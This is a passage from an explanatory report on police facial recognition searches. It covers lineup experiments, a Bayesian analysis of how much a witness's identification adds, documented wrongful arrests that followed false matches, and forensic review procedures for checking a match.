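| The offender | 102 | 54.90 | 14.71 | 30.39 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.17 | 32.21 | 59.62 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.65 | 34.13 | 57.21 |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 images | 104 | 20.19 | 42.31 | 37.50 |

Students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the lookalikes from the smaller ones, and both differences were statistically significant. With the smallest gallery, students picked each filler in about 6% of lineups on average and the lookalike only slightly more often. With the largest, they picked each filler in about 8% and the lookalike in 20%. The *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, from separate research that used crime videos, puts an ordinary innocent suspect's risk of being picked from a six-person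 lineup at 4.9%.

The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. When they picked someone, their average confidence was 7.5 if the lineup contained the offender, and 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three galleries, from smallest to largest. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The largest gallery's average was significantly higher than the middle one's but not the smallest's. The averages also include picks of fillers, which made up 44 of the 65 picks with the largest gallery, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalikes alone.

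The experiment had two phases, which makes some comparisons less reliable. Students in the first phase saw the offender and the lookalikes from the two smaller galleries. In the second phase, lookalikes from the largest gallery took the offender's place. The researchers also replaced two of the six offenders because photographs from the largest gallery had already appeared in those offenders' lineups. The 55% and 20% figures therefore come from different students and partly different faces, and the second figure is based on only six lookalikes.

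Using only Black men kept the galleries' demographic mix from affecting the results, but the numbers may differ for other groups. The researchers did not record the students' race, so they could not tell whether it affected the results.

Real witnesses may have seen the offender once, briefly and in fear, and may wait weeks for a lineup, whereas the students had just studied five photographs of him. A weaker memory could make witnesses more likely to confuse two men, or it could make them more reluctant to pick anyone. The study also had no reviewer to check the lookalikes.

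Police galleries can be far larger than 24,000 images, and Argueta and colleagues expect these larger galleries to lead to more mistaken picks. That is plausible, but the rate of mistaken picks hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 images and then more than doubled, so these results cannot be used to predict the rate for a gallery of millions.

### How much the witness's choice adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that the suspect is the offender mean a probability of 75%. After a witness picks the suspect:

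*new odds = old odds × (chance of picking the suspect if he is the offender ÷ chance of picking him if he is not)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the experiment, students picked the true offender in 54.9% of lineups. With the smallest gallery, they picked the lookalike in 8.17%, so the ratio is 54.9 ÷ 8.17, or about 6.7. With the largest gallery, they picked the lookalike in 20.19%, so the ratio is 54.9 ÷ 20.19, or about 2.7. If the odds were even before the lineup, they become 6.7 to 1 (87%) with the smallest gallery and 2.7 to 1 (73%) with the largest.

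The table gives the probability that the suspect is the offender after a witness has picked him. This probability depends heavily on the starting odds.

| Probability before the lineup | After a pick, 500 images | After a pick, about 24,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 35% | 78% | 59% |
| 10% | 43% | 23% |

The middle row uses an estimate from *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) that only 35% of ordinary police lineups in Houston, Texas, contained a guilty suspect. Wixted and Mickes know of no comparable estimate for any other place. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* points out that even a very confident identification deserves scepticism where suspects are almost never guilty.

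These percentages illustrate the reasoning with laboratory rates and should not be applied to a real case. The 20% figure comes from 21 picks in 104 lineups. Even if the lineups were independent of one another, sampling error in that figure alone would allow a likelihood ratio anywhere from about 2 to 4.4.

Wixted and Mickes give a much more favourable account of witnesses. In a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, about 97% of high-confidence picks of a suspect were correct, assuming that half of the suspects were guilty. Their statistical model of 348 real lineups in Houston produced a similar figure. But these results are for well-run lineups, in which police have an independent reason to suspect the person and an innocent suspect resembles the offender no more than the fillers do. When they tested the Houston data, they found no sign that innocent suspects stood out. They also acknowledge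 that choosing a suspect for his resemblance to a publicised photograph could bias a lineup, and a face search chooses suspects in much the same way. The 97% figure therefore cannot be applied to lineups that follow a match.

Some American courts have treated the search as irrelevant once a person has confirmed its result. Rouse quotes a Maryland court that said in 2017 that facial recognition's "reliability does not matter", because the software's identification was not itself evidence. In 2023 a New Jersey court held that the reason for putting someone in a lineup had no bearing on whether the procedure was unduly suggestive, though it let the defendant obtain information about the search. Ignoring the search is a mistake because, as the calculation shows, the same choice by the same witness can more than double the strength of the case or add much less, depending on how police found the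 suspect.

Fillers who look more like the suspect would help only partly. Witnesses would mistakenly pick some of them instead of an innocent suspect, but Rouse cites research in which fillers from a large database looked so similar to the suspect that witnesses identified the real culprit less often. Police also could not take fillers from the rest of the candidate list, because fillers must be known to be innocent and one of the other matches may be the offender.

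### More people looking at the same face

Finding more witnesses does not remove the problem. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, cites the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent American. A crime victim picked him out on the street, and four more victims then identified him in lineups. Each had a separate memory, but a man who looks very like the offender will look like him to all of them. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 for each witness would be a mistake, because it assumes that the witnesses' errors are independent.

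A witness remembers the event and may have noticed something the camera missed, such as a voice or a scar. An officer who compares the still with the suspect's photograph does not have that memory and is only repeating the reviewer's task. The same is true of someone who views the photograph in a lineup but did not see the crime. Fitzgerald notes that in one Detroit case, a security guard who had never witnessed the crime picked out the suspect.

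Relatives and friends can contribute more, because they already know the suspect's face. A brother who says "that isn't him" deserves serious attention, although he may want to protect the suspect. If he says it is him, he could still be mistaking a lookalike in a blurred picture for his brother, especially if police have already told him about the match.

Suppose police publish the still before running a search, and a former colleague rings to name a man. If the software then proposes the same man out of millions, the agreement means more than if an officer had shown the colleague the match and asked for confirmation, because the colleague could have named anyone. Both identifications still depend on the man's face, so the police would have good reason to investigate him but no other link between him and the crime.

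### Evidence that does not depend on the face

For this purpose, evidence is independent of a match if looking like the offender does not make the evidence more likely to point to an innocent person. In a shop robbery, for example, an innocent lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have left a fingerprint on the till or to have had his phone beside the shop at the time.

Phone records show the difference this makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of records placing the suspect's phone at the shop is 70% if he is the robber, since some robbers leave their phones at home, and 1% if he is an innocent lookalike with no other reason to be there. Records placing it there would multiply the odds that he is the robber by 70, compared with 2.7 for the witness in the large-gallery example. A 50% chance that he is the robber would rise to about 99%.

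Independent evidence can also clear a suspect. A receipt for a card payment across town at the time of the robbery would make his guilt much less likely, provided he made the payment himself. A lineup could not show that he was elsewhere, however well the police ran it.

Fitzgerald uses fingerprints to show that the type of lead determines what a witness can add. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, investigators wrongly linked a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The error gave no reason to think Mayfield looked like Ouhnane Daoud, the man whose print it was. If a witness had seen Daoud and then picked Mayfield from a fair lineup, the choice would have been separate evidence, because Mayfield's face had played no part in making him a suspect.

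Fingerprint matching has a similar circularity. A database search finds the prints most like the one from the crime scene, so a second examiner who confirms the likeness may repeat the first examiner's mistake. A fingerprint is good support for a face match, as a witness is for a fingerprint match, but a second comparison of the same kind is not a strong check.

Police can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. If a reviewer chooses one man from a candidate list because he lives near the shop, the investigating officer cannot later treat his address as independent evidence against him, since it already helped to select him. The officer can avoid this mistake only if the reviewer records what they knew when they accepted the match.

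### Evidence before the lineup

In 2020, six experts appointed by the American Psychology-Law Society recommended that police have "evidence-based grounds to suspect that an individual is guilty of the specific crime" before putting that person in a lineup, and that they write those grounds down beforehand. The National Academies explain that merely appearing in a lineup makes someone much more likely to face prosecution. They cite a survey in which a significant fraction of American police agencies believed they needed no evidence, or little more than a hunch, to include a person.

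The recommendation does not settle whether a match counts as evidence-based grounds. A match is more than a hunch, since a good algorithm can find the right person among millions. But if a match alone justified a lineup, the witness would be judging the suspect on the same feature that led police to him. Requiring some evidence unrelated to his face, as Indiana now does by law, fits the recommendation's purpose better.

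Such evidence raises the odds before the lineup, but it does not help the witness tell a lookalike from the offender. If other evidence had brought the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, a pick with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 would raise the probability to about 96%, and most of the case would rest on the other evidence, as it should.

A drawback of the rule is that police who have only a CCTV still and a witness may never identify a guilty person without a lineup. But showing the witness a match too early can also damage the investigation. A lineup can alter the memory it tests, and witnesses often become more certain over time without becoming more accurate. The National Academies describe the case of Uriah Courtney, whom a victim first identified with 60% confidence. By the trial she was sure, and he spent eight years in prison before DNA evidence excluded him. If a witness picks a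 lookalike and the real offender is found later, police cannot restore the memory the witness had before the first lineup.

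## Wrongful arrests and the contrary evidence that was ignored

In most of the known wrongful arrests after a facial recognition search, police could have discovered before the arrest that they had the wrong person. The suspect lived hundreds of miles away, had bank records from another state or looked different from the offender. Some officers never looked for such evidence, and others allegedly had it but did not tell the judge who issued the warrant about it.

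### Five arrests compared

Four of the five arrests in the table happened in the United States and one in England, so the AI Act did not apply to any of them. Much of the detail comes from the suspects' side. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, represents Robert Williams and Robert Dillon. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) sets out Williams's claim against Detroit, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out Dillon's against Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Gould, who describes the English case in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, is Choudhury's solicitor. The record of Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis is fuller, because The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) draws on police video and a detective's testimony. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, have admitted several mistakes in Angela Lipps's case.

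| | Probe image | Contrary evidence | When police could have known | Time in custody | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Williams** | Dark, blurred still of a man in a hat, looking away | He was driving home from work outside Detroit | Before the arrest, by asking him | About 30 hours | Case dismissed; $300,000 settlement |
| **Gatlin** | Blurred still; hood and surgical mask hid part of the face | The victim first pointed to another man | At the lineup | 16 months, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor | Case dismissed; he sued |
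| **Dillon** | Grainy restaurant footage | He lived over 300 miles away, but the offender was a "regular" | Before the warrant application | Overnight | Charges dropped; he sued |
| **Lipps** | Photograph on a fake ID card | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | Before the warrant application, by checking where she had been | More than five months | Charges dismissed, but prosecutors may refile them; she sued |
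| **Choudhury** | CCTV still | He lived over 100 miles away and looked different in person | Before the arrest, by checking his address and current appearance | Almost 10 hours | Released; he is suing |

The match does not explain all of Lipps's time in jail. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her own complaint says that her months in a Tennessee jail overlapped with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. But the harm also went beyond jail time, as Lipps says she lost her home and her car while she was there.

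### Poor pictures and pictures of the wrong person

The thief in Williams's case took watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018 and never looked directly into the camera. A detective submitted a still anyway, and the Michigan State Police returned a match to the photograph on Williams's expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph of him, which had not come up as a likely match. This should have worried the investigating officer, because a match to only one old photograph may result from features of that photograph rather than the man's face. The officer knew about the newer photograph, since he later used it in a lineup, but he did not ask the state police about the discrepancy. He also did not ask for the similarity score or the other candidates, which the state's report left out.

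In spring 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, searched with the photograph on a fake ID using Clearview AI, whose gallery contains billions of pictures from the internet, and the search led to Lipps. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also submitted surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. The ID photograph was the wrong picture to use. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the photograph on a fake ID need not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card.

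In Miami in 2024, police arrested Jason Vernau after facial recognition software correctly identified him in a bank's surveillance picture. He had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, The Washington Post reports, and Vernau spent three days in jail. A second reviewer would not have helped him, because the match was correct. Police needed to check the time of the transaction or his bank account.

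### People who confirmed the likeness

The Michigan examiner who reviewed the search in the watch theft chose Williams from hundreds of photographs. In 2023 she testified that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern", and mentioned his lips, his cheeks and the whites of his eyes. These are all similarities, as one would expect from automation bias, but the testimony is weak evidence that she neglected the differences, because she was explaining, four years later, why she had thought the two faces matched.

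The investigating officer then tried to arrange a lineup with the shop's staff, but they did not take part, so he turned to a security consultant who had seen only the recording. According to the ACLU, another detective had already told her about the match, and she held a still from the recording while she looked at the six photographs. Her choice of Williams only repeated the examiner's comparison with the same poor picture.

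The witness in Gatlin's case was the victim, a security guard whom two men had beaten on a railway platform. The attack left him with a brain injury, and he told the officers he remembered very little. He narrowed six photographs down to two and pointed to the man who was not Gatlin, saying "I want to say it's him." Instead of accepting this, an officer encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. When he then picked Gatlin, the officer said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. A judge later watched the police video and excluded the identification. The lead detective testified that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

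Dillon's lineup had the same basic fault as Williams's. According to the ACLU, the restaurant employee who chose him had not seen the offender try to lure a child away. In an April 2026 list of cases, ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the false match from a lineup. The Notre Dame lineup experiment gives reason to expect such mistakes.

Officers can also pressure someone into giving the answer they want. Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022 for an assault on a bus driver after a probation officer identified him as the attacker. Sawyer said he had been at his sister-in-law's house. His wife confronted the probation officer, who apologised and withdrew the statement. The Washington Post reports that police had pressured the probation officer into making it. The county's chief prosecutor later agreed that police should not have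 arrested Sawyer.

### Unchecked alibis and visible differences

When police search a gallery that covers the whole country or the internet, most lookalikes will live far from the crime, so a false match will typically be someone with a distant address. A distant address does not prove innocence, because fraudsters travel, and Zibolski described the Fargo thefts as part of a large organised scheme. Officers therefore need some evidence that the person was in the area.

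Fargo police apparently did not look for contrary evidence in the Lipps case. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had been in North Dakota. Her public defender told KFGO, a local radio station, that police had compared her Facebook pictures with the woman in the video and then stopped. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest, and a detective wrote in court documents that her face, build and hairstyle appeared to match. She says in her complaint that her build, features and tattoos were different.

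Police arrested the Tennessee woman on 14 July 2025, but a Fargo detective did not interview her until 19 December, 158 days later. She was released five days after the interview because her lawyer had produced bank records. Fargo police say they learned only on 5 December that she was in custody. Her lawyers dispute this and told Sottile, for *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, that they had seen a 14 July email notifying North Dakota officers of the arrest.

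West Fargo police had received the match first and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. The two departments were investigating different incidents, so their evidence may have differed. Still, West Fargo's decision shows that officers could treat this match as a lead without bringing charges.

Distance was stronger evidence in Dillon's favour. A restaurant employee had described the offender as a regular customer, and Dillon, a self-employed crab fisherman from Fort Myers, was unlikely to be a regular at a McDonald's more than 300 miles away. The ACLU says the investigating officer also had number-plate search results indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident. Together these facts needed explaining, even though he could have travelled in another person's car.

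In some cases, the suspect's body was evidence against the match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, after a false match and a lineup. Yu and Wessler also mention Michael Oliver, who had tattoos covering both arms, and Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Facial recognition compares only faces, and a reviewer who sees only a cropped picture may do the same, so someone has to compare the suspect with the whole recording. Weight can change, and a pregnancy is evidence against a match only if the crime was recent, but these differences should at least have led police to look again.

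Choudhury's picture was in the British police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was taken more than four years before the burglary he was suspected of. Gould believes the reviewers saw a broad resemblance between two men of Asian appearance and missed the individual differences. The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the CCTV still, which suggests a recent photograph could have prevented the arrest. The old custody photograph may have looked more like the burglar than Choudhury does now, so the officers' quick agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

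The clearest contrary evidence was in the case of Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested in 2019. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else, but officers did not wait for the results, according to Yu and Wessler. Parks spent ten days in jail and later received a $300,000 settlement, in which the town did not admit wrongdoing.

### What police left out of warrant applications

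A judge who issues an arrest warrant in the United States must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime. The judge depends largely on what the police write. In Williams's case, the investigating officer wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit". The ACLU says he did not mention the quality of the still, the expired licence or the fact that the witness had not seen the crime. The state police had warned in capital letters in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause.

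A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience then approved the application, followed by a prosecutor and a magistrate, neither of whom received the recording. Their approvals did not strengthen the check, because all three relied on the same incomplete account.

The application for Dillon's arrest had similar gaps, according to the ACLU. It omitted the number-plate search, his denial and the ways he looked different from the offender. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had told the investigating officer that the software had found a "93% match". An officer without training could easily mistake that similarity score for a 93% chance of having the right person. The sheriff, whom Dillon is also suing, had told local journalists that if anyone offered a facial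 recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

Police in Maryland obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, without knowing who had run the facial recognition search that led to her. A bank investigator had sent a fraudster's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with her name and photograph. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, which made a stranger's search look like an established suspicion. Detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought they looked similar. She spent six months in jail, although social media posts could have placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds.

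Coen (2026) reports in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* that Zibolski defended the Fargo investigation in March 2026 by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause. This fairly answers the suggestion that one detective acted alone, but it does not show that anyone checked the match, because the detectives themselves had misunderstood which picture the search had used.

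### Automation bias or poor police work?

Automation bias is hard to prove in a single case because it depends on why an officer disregarded contrary evidence. In *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, written for a network of civil liberties groups, Ojo sees it in some of the American arrests because officers tried to confirm the match rather than disprove it. But detectives can do the same with a suspect identified without facial recognition. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 American exonerations between 1989 and early 2025, and most police had no facial recognition for much of that time.

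Gatlin's case is among the stronger candidates for automation bias. The officers had a very poor picture and a victim who could not remember his attacker, yet they steered the victim away from another man and towards Gatlin. They might have done the same with a suspect from an anonymous tip, but they had little reason other than the software match to prefer Gatlin. Parks's arrest also fits, because police acted on a match while stronger physical evidence was available. The arrests of Woodruff and Trevis Williams fit too, because their visible differences from the perpetrators should have raised doubts, although in Woodruff's case a witness had also picked her out, which reassured the police.

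The Dillon case is more ambiguous. If the officer dismissed the number-plate results because of the "93% match", that was automation bias. But the ACLU accuses him of deliberately leaving them out of his application. If he did so because they would weaken it, he understood their importance, and the omission would be misconduct even if he also trusted the software too much.

Vernau's and Lipps's arrests look more like ordinary poor investigation. The detectives misunderstood what a picture showed and did not check the suspect's whereabouts or actions. They could have made the same mistakes if a colleague had recognised the face. Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski attributed the errors in the Lipps case to a lack of knowledge or an oversight and said he had found no sign of malicious or intentional conduct (KFGO, *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026).

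Robert Williams's arrest probably involved both automation bias and poor police work. The state examiner may have trusted the candidate list too much, but the lineup and the warrant application would have been bad practice after any kind of lead. Detroit's police chief at the time called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Either explanation could fit Choudhury's case, because Gould infers the reviewers' reasoning from their mistake.

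### The lawsuits in Fargo and Jacksonville

In September 2026, Lipps sued Fargo and the detective who requested her warrant, seeking $10 million. Prosecutors had dismissed the charges "without prejudice", so they can bring them again. Her lawyer told Ratanpal that the authorities had not formally cleared her (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Zibolski, who has since left the department, had apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The city denies her allegations and has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

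In Florida, the ACLU amended Dillon's complaint in July 2026 to add a second arrest involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had relied on a false match and a lineup in a car theft case. The suspect, Jalil Richardson, lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, and spent nearly three months in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating search results as probable cause.

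### Fifteen departments out of 23

The Washington Post sought police records to find out how often police arrest people based on a facial recognition match, which individual lawsuits cannot show. It identified 75 American departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules.

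The most direct evidence of automation bias comes from some of the records, in which officers described the matches in their own words. In one police report, an officer called an uncorroborated match a "100% match". In another, an officer wrote that the software had enabled police to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

Fifteen of the 23 departments with detailed records, or 65%, had made such arrests, but this is not an estimate for American police as a whole. Among all 40 departments, the share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 80%, depending on how many of the 17 with vague records had made such arrests. The other 35 departments did not share such records, and Clearview AI alone has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools. Departments with detailed records might be more careful than others, or they might have left more evidence of their mistakes.

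The figure also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that once arrested someone on a match alone counts as much as one that does so every week. Some of the people arrested may also be guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without independent corroboration. One suspect later pleaded guilty to theft, and three cases were still open when the Post published its findings. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying suspects. Still, the investigation shows that arrests without corroboration were not confined to a few notorious cases.

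### Why the known cases give no error rate

In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted 14, and the ACLU's July complaint refers to 15. The lists differ partly because they use different definitions. The Post included Vernau, but Yu and Wessler did not, presumably because the software had identified him correctly.

The number of known cases has grown mainly because cases take a long time to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest became public only in April 2026, and an October 2024 arrest in Phoenix became public in January 2026. Both happened before the Post published its count. Other cases may never emerge, because only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they had used facial recognition. The police complaint against Gatlin, for example, said only that he "has been identified".

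Some disputes remain unresolved. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, maintained that the software had misidentified him. According to the ACLU, he could not get enough information before trial to challenge the facial recognition search. Yu and Wessler's list does not include him.

An error rate needs a denominator, such as the number of searches or the number of arrests that followed a match. No national figure exists for either, since most American departments do not have to report that they use the software and few keep records of its use. If police had made 10,000 arrests after matches, 15 wrongful arrests would be a rate of 0.15%. With 1,000 arrests, the rate would be 1.5%, or 15% if only one wrongful arrest in ten became public. The known cases are compatible with all of these hypothetical rates.

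Defenders of the technology reply that the known mistakes are few compared with the searches police make and the crimes they solve. After Williams sued Detroit, supporters called his arrest an isolated mistake. Police credit facial recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which has led to more than 1,200 convictions. This is a reasonable argument against banning the software. Fifteen wrongful arrests over several years do not show that matches are usually wrong, and ending the searches would leave some crimes unsolved.

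But police cannot show that wrongful arrests are rare either, because they have no total to compare them with. The Capitol investigation is a poor defence of arresting people on a facial recognition match alone, because federal investigators backed up their identifications with phone location data and social media posts.

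## How to check a match before it reaches investigators

The examiner who picked out Robert Williams later explained the choice by listing features that looked alike. A stricter procedure might have made the differences harder to overlook. Forensic scientists have developed one for fingerprints and other traces, and much of it suits facial recognition. Under this procedure, the reviewer studies the probe image by itself, receives other information only when the comparison requires it, and does not know what a colleague concluded.

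The table lists the steps in order. Researchers have tested some of them on faces, mostly with untrained volunteers, and borrowed others from different fields.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Reject unsuitable probe images | Faces: people do worse with poor pictures |
| Describe the probe before seeing candidates | Borrowed from fingerprint and DNA work |
| Hide criminal history | Faces: it changed whom volunteers picked |
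| Hide similarity scores | Faces: mixed results |
| Shuffle the candidate list | Borrowed from fingerprint work |
| Compare feature by feature | Faces: mixed results |
| Allow "no match" and "inconclusive" | Faces: indirect |
| Add a second reviewer | Faces: pairs did better than individuals |
| Keep the second reviewer blind to the first answer | Faces: other people's answers swayed volunteers |
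| Record both judgments | Professional guidance, not experiments |

### Quick review and full examination

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body that writes guidelines for this work, distinguishes facial examiners from facial reviewers (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*). Examiners are specialists who may give expert evidence. Reviewers are a more varied group that includes passport and police staff, and their training varies.

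The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from OSAC, an American organisation that develops forensic standards, makes a similar distinction between types of comparison. A review typically supports an investigation, for instance by suggesting a name for an unknown suspect, and may leave only a limited record. An examination typically supports testimony in court and needs more rigour and fuller notes. A third type, "assessment", is a quick comparison made at a checkpoint, which is close to what an officer does with a live alert.

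Police searches normally get a review rather than a full comparison, partly because full comparisons are slow. The Danish National ID Centre, which checks identities for immigration authorities, takes half a day to complete one, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, and one full comparison per search would take about 15,500 working days. It is more realistic to review every candidate list quickly and do a full comparison only for matches that the reviewer wants to pass on.

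### Check the picture before the search

In a forensic comparison, the examiner first decides whether the picture is good enough to use. The factors OSAC lists include resolution, lighting, focus, head angle and anything covering the face. It makes sense to decide before the search, because a convincing candidate may tempt the reviewer to overrate a poor picture. Some British users have skipped this check. Bot Mutiny reported in November 2026 that inspectors found they had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces.

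Reviewers need a written rule for deciding whether a picture is clear enough to use, as well as their own impression of it, because people can remain confident when a picture is too poor to judge. A minimum number of pixels between the pupils is not enough on its own, since a large face in deep shadow may show less detail than a small one in good light. The Danish centre instead counts visible facial features, and its examiners cannot choose the most certain conclusions if fewer than five of the main ones are visible.

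Software can sometimes match a picture that people cannot judge by eye. Police might still find the right person by searching with it, but no reviewer could check the match, so the correct result of the review would be "inconclusive", however high the score.

Someone must also check that the picture shows the right person at the right time. This check would have helped Angela Lipps and Jason Vernau, but it requires knowledge of the case that could bias the reviewer. *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes how three border and immigration agencies handle this. A case manager assesses the images and removes background information before the examiners start work. One agency also compared the images supplied as pictures of the same unknown person to make sure they all showed one person. Another did not have enough staff for a separate case manager,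 so one of its examiners knew the full case.

### Describe the face before seeing a candidate

Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first studies only the trace from the crime scene and notes its distinctive features. The examiner sees the suspect's fingerprint or other reference material only afterwards. The method restricts later changes to the first analysis and requires a record of them.

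This order guards against circular reasoning. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudge. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in sequence after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombings, partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in that case.

In the shop robbery, the reviewer might write that the robber's earlobe hangs free, that a hat hides the hairline, and that a dark spot on the left cheek could be a mole or a fault in the recording. If the candidate's earlobe joins the cheek directly, the note makes this difference hard to ignore. If the candidate has a mole on his left cheek, the reviewer can't later claim that the still clearly showed one.

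The case for this step rests on fingerprint and DNA work because there is little direct evidence from faces. In the exercise that Dutot and colleagues describe, two agencies analysed all five images before comparing any. The third analysed the images for its second comparison only after examining the reference photograph closely during the first, so its examiners may have looked for features they already knew. All six examiners from the three agencies still reached the right conclusion in both comparisons. The exercise was too small to show whether the order matters, but the agencies agreed that analysing everything first was better practice.

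### What to hide and for how long

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of sequential unmasking that ranks information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. Examiners never see irrelevant information, and they start with the information that is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them.

A criminal record is irrelevant at this stage because it doesn't help establish whether two faces match, yet it influenced whom Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers picked. The investigating officer may need the record later, but the reviewer does not. Because faces age, the reviewer needs to know the date of the gallery photograph, but only after describing the probe.

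It is less clear whether to hide similarity scores. Random scores changed how similar the same volunteers thought the faces were, but accurate scores can improve reviewers' decisions.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest either hiding the scores or revealing them after the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer could then change the decision but would have to document the change. Revealing the scores later seems better because it preserves an independent judgment and still lets the reviewer use the software's. It does not remove automation bias, since Hua and colleagues' volunteers often abandoned correct guesses when the system contradicted them. If a reviewer changes "no match" to "match" after seeing the score, the safest course is to send the case to someone else.

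The evidence on rank comes from fingerprint comparison, where some examiners have proposed shuffling the candidate list. But accurate software usually puts the right person first if he is in the gallery, so a reviewer with a shuffled list of 50 would have to study many more strangers before reaching him. People also make more mistakes with long lists, so shuffling works best with a short one.

Even without scores or ranks, the reviewer knows that the software proposed everyone on the list. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who are known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Picking one of them would be a clear error, so police could also use these faces to estimate error rates. Two other suggestions come from research on eyewitness lineups: telling reviewers that the offender may not be on the list, and showing them one candidate at a time so that they do not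 simply choose the closest match.

### Compare features and account for the differences

OSAC recommends morphological analysis, which means comparing the face part by part. The reviewer compares the shape of the ear, then its lobe and rim, and examines the nose, the mouth and any scars or marks in the same detail. Labels such as "round face" are too vague because people apply them differently. OSAC rules out measuring distances and angles between features, which can mislead when the camera and pose differ. Reviewers may lay one image over the other, but only as an aid.

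Experiments have produced inconsistent results on whether comparing features makes people more accurate. OSAC bases its recommendation largely on practitioners' experience and acknowledges that super-recognisers can be as accurate as trained examiners. But comparing features also produces specific reasons, such as "the ears differ", which a colleague or defence lawyer can examine and challenge more easily than a general impression.

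The hardest part is deciding what a difference between images means. Dutot and colleagues compared six examiners' notes on two sets of images of the same man. Three examiners recorded a difference in his neck and attributed it to age, three recorded a difference in his facial marks, and one thought his eyes looked different. All six gave these differences little or no weight because of the image quality, his expression or his age, and correctly concluded that the images probably showed the same person.

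They were right to discount those differences, but a reviewer influenced by automation bias could explain away a real one the same way. The earlier notes on the probe help in judging such explanations. Shadow is a credible explanation for a difference in the left ear if the reviewer noted the shadow before seeing any candidate, and less credible if the reviewer first mentioned it after finding the difference.

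### Let reviewers say "no match" or "inconclusive"

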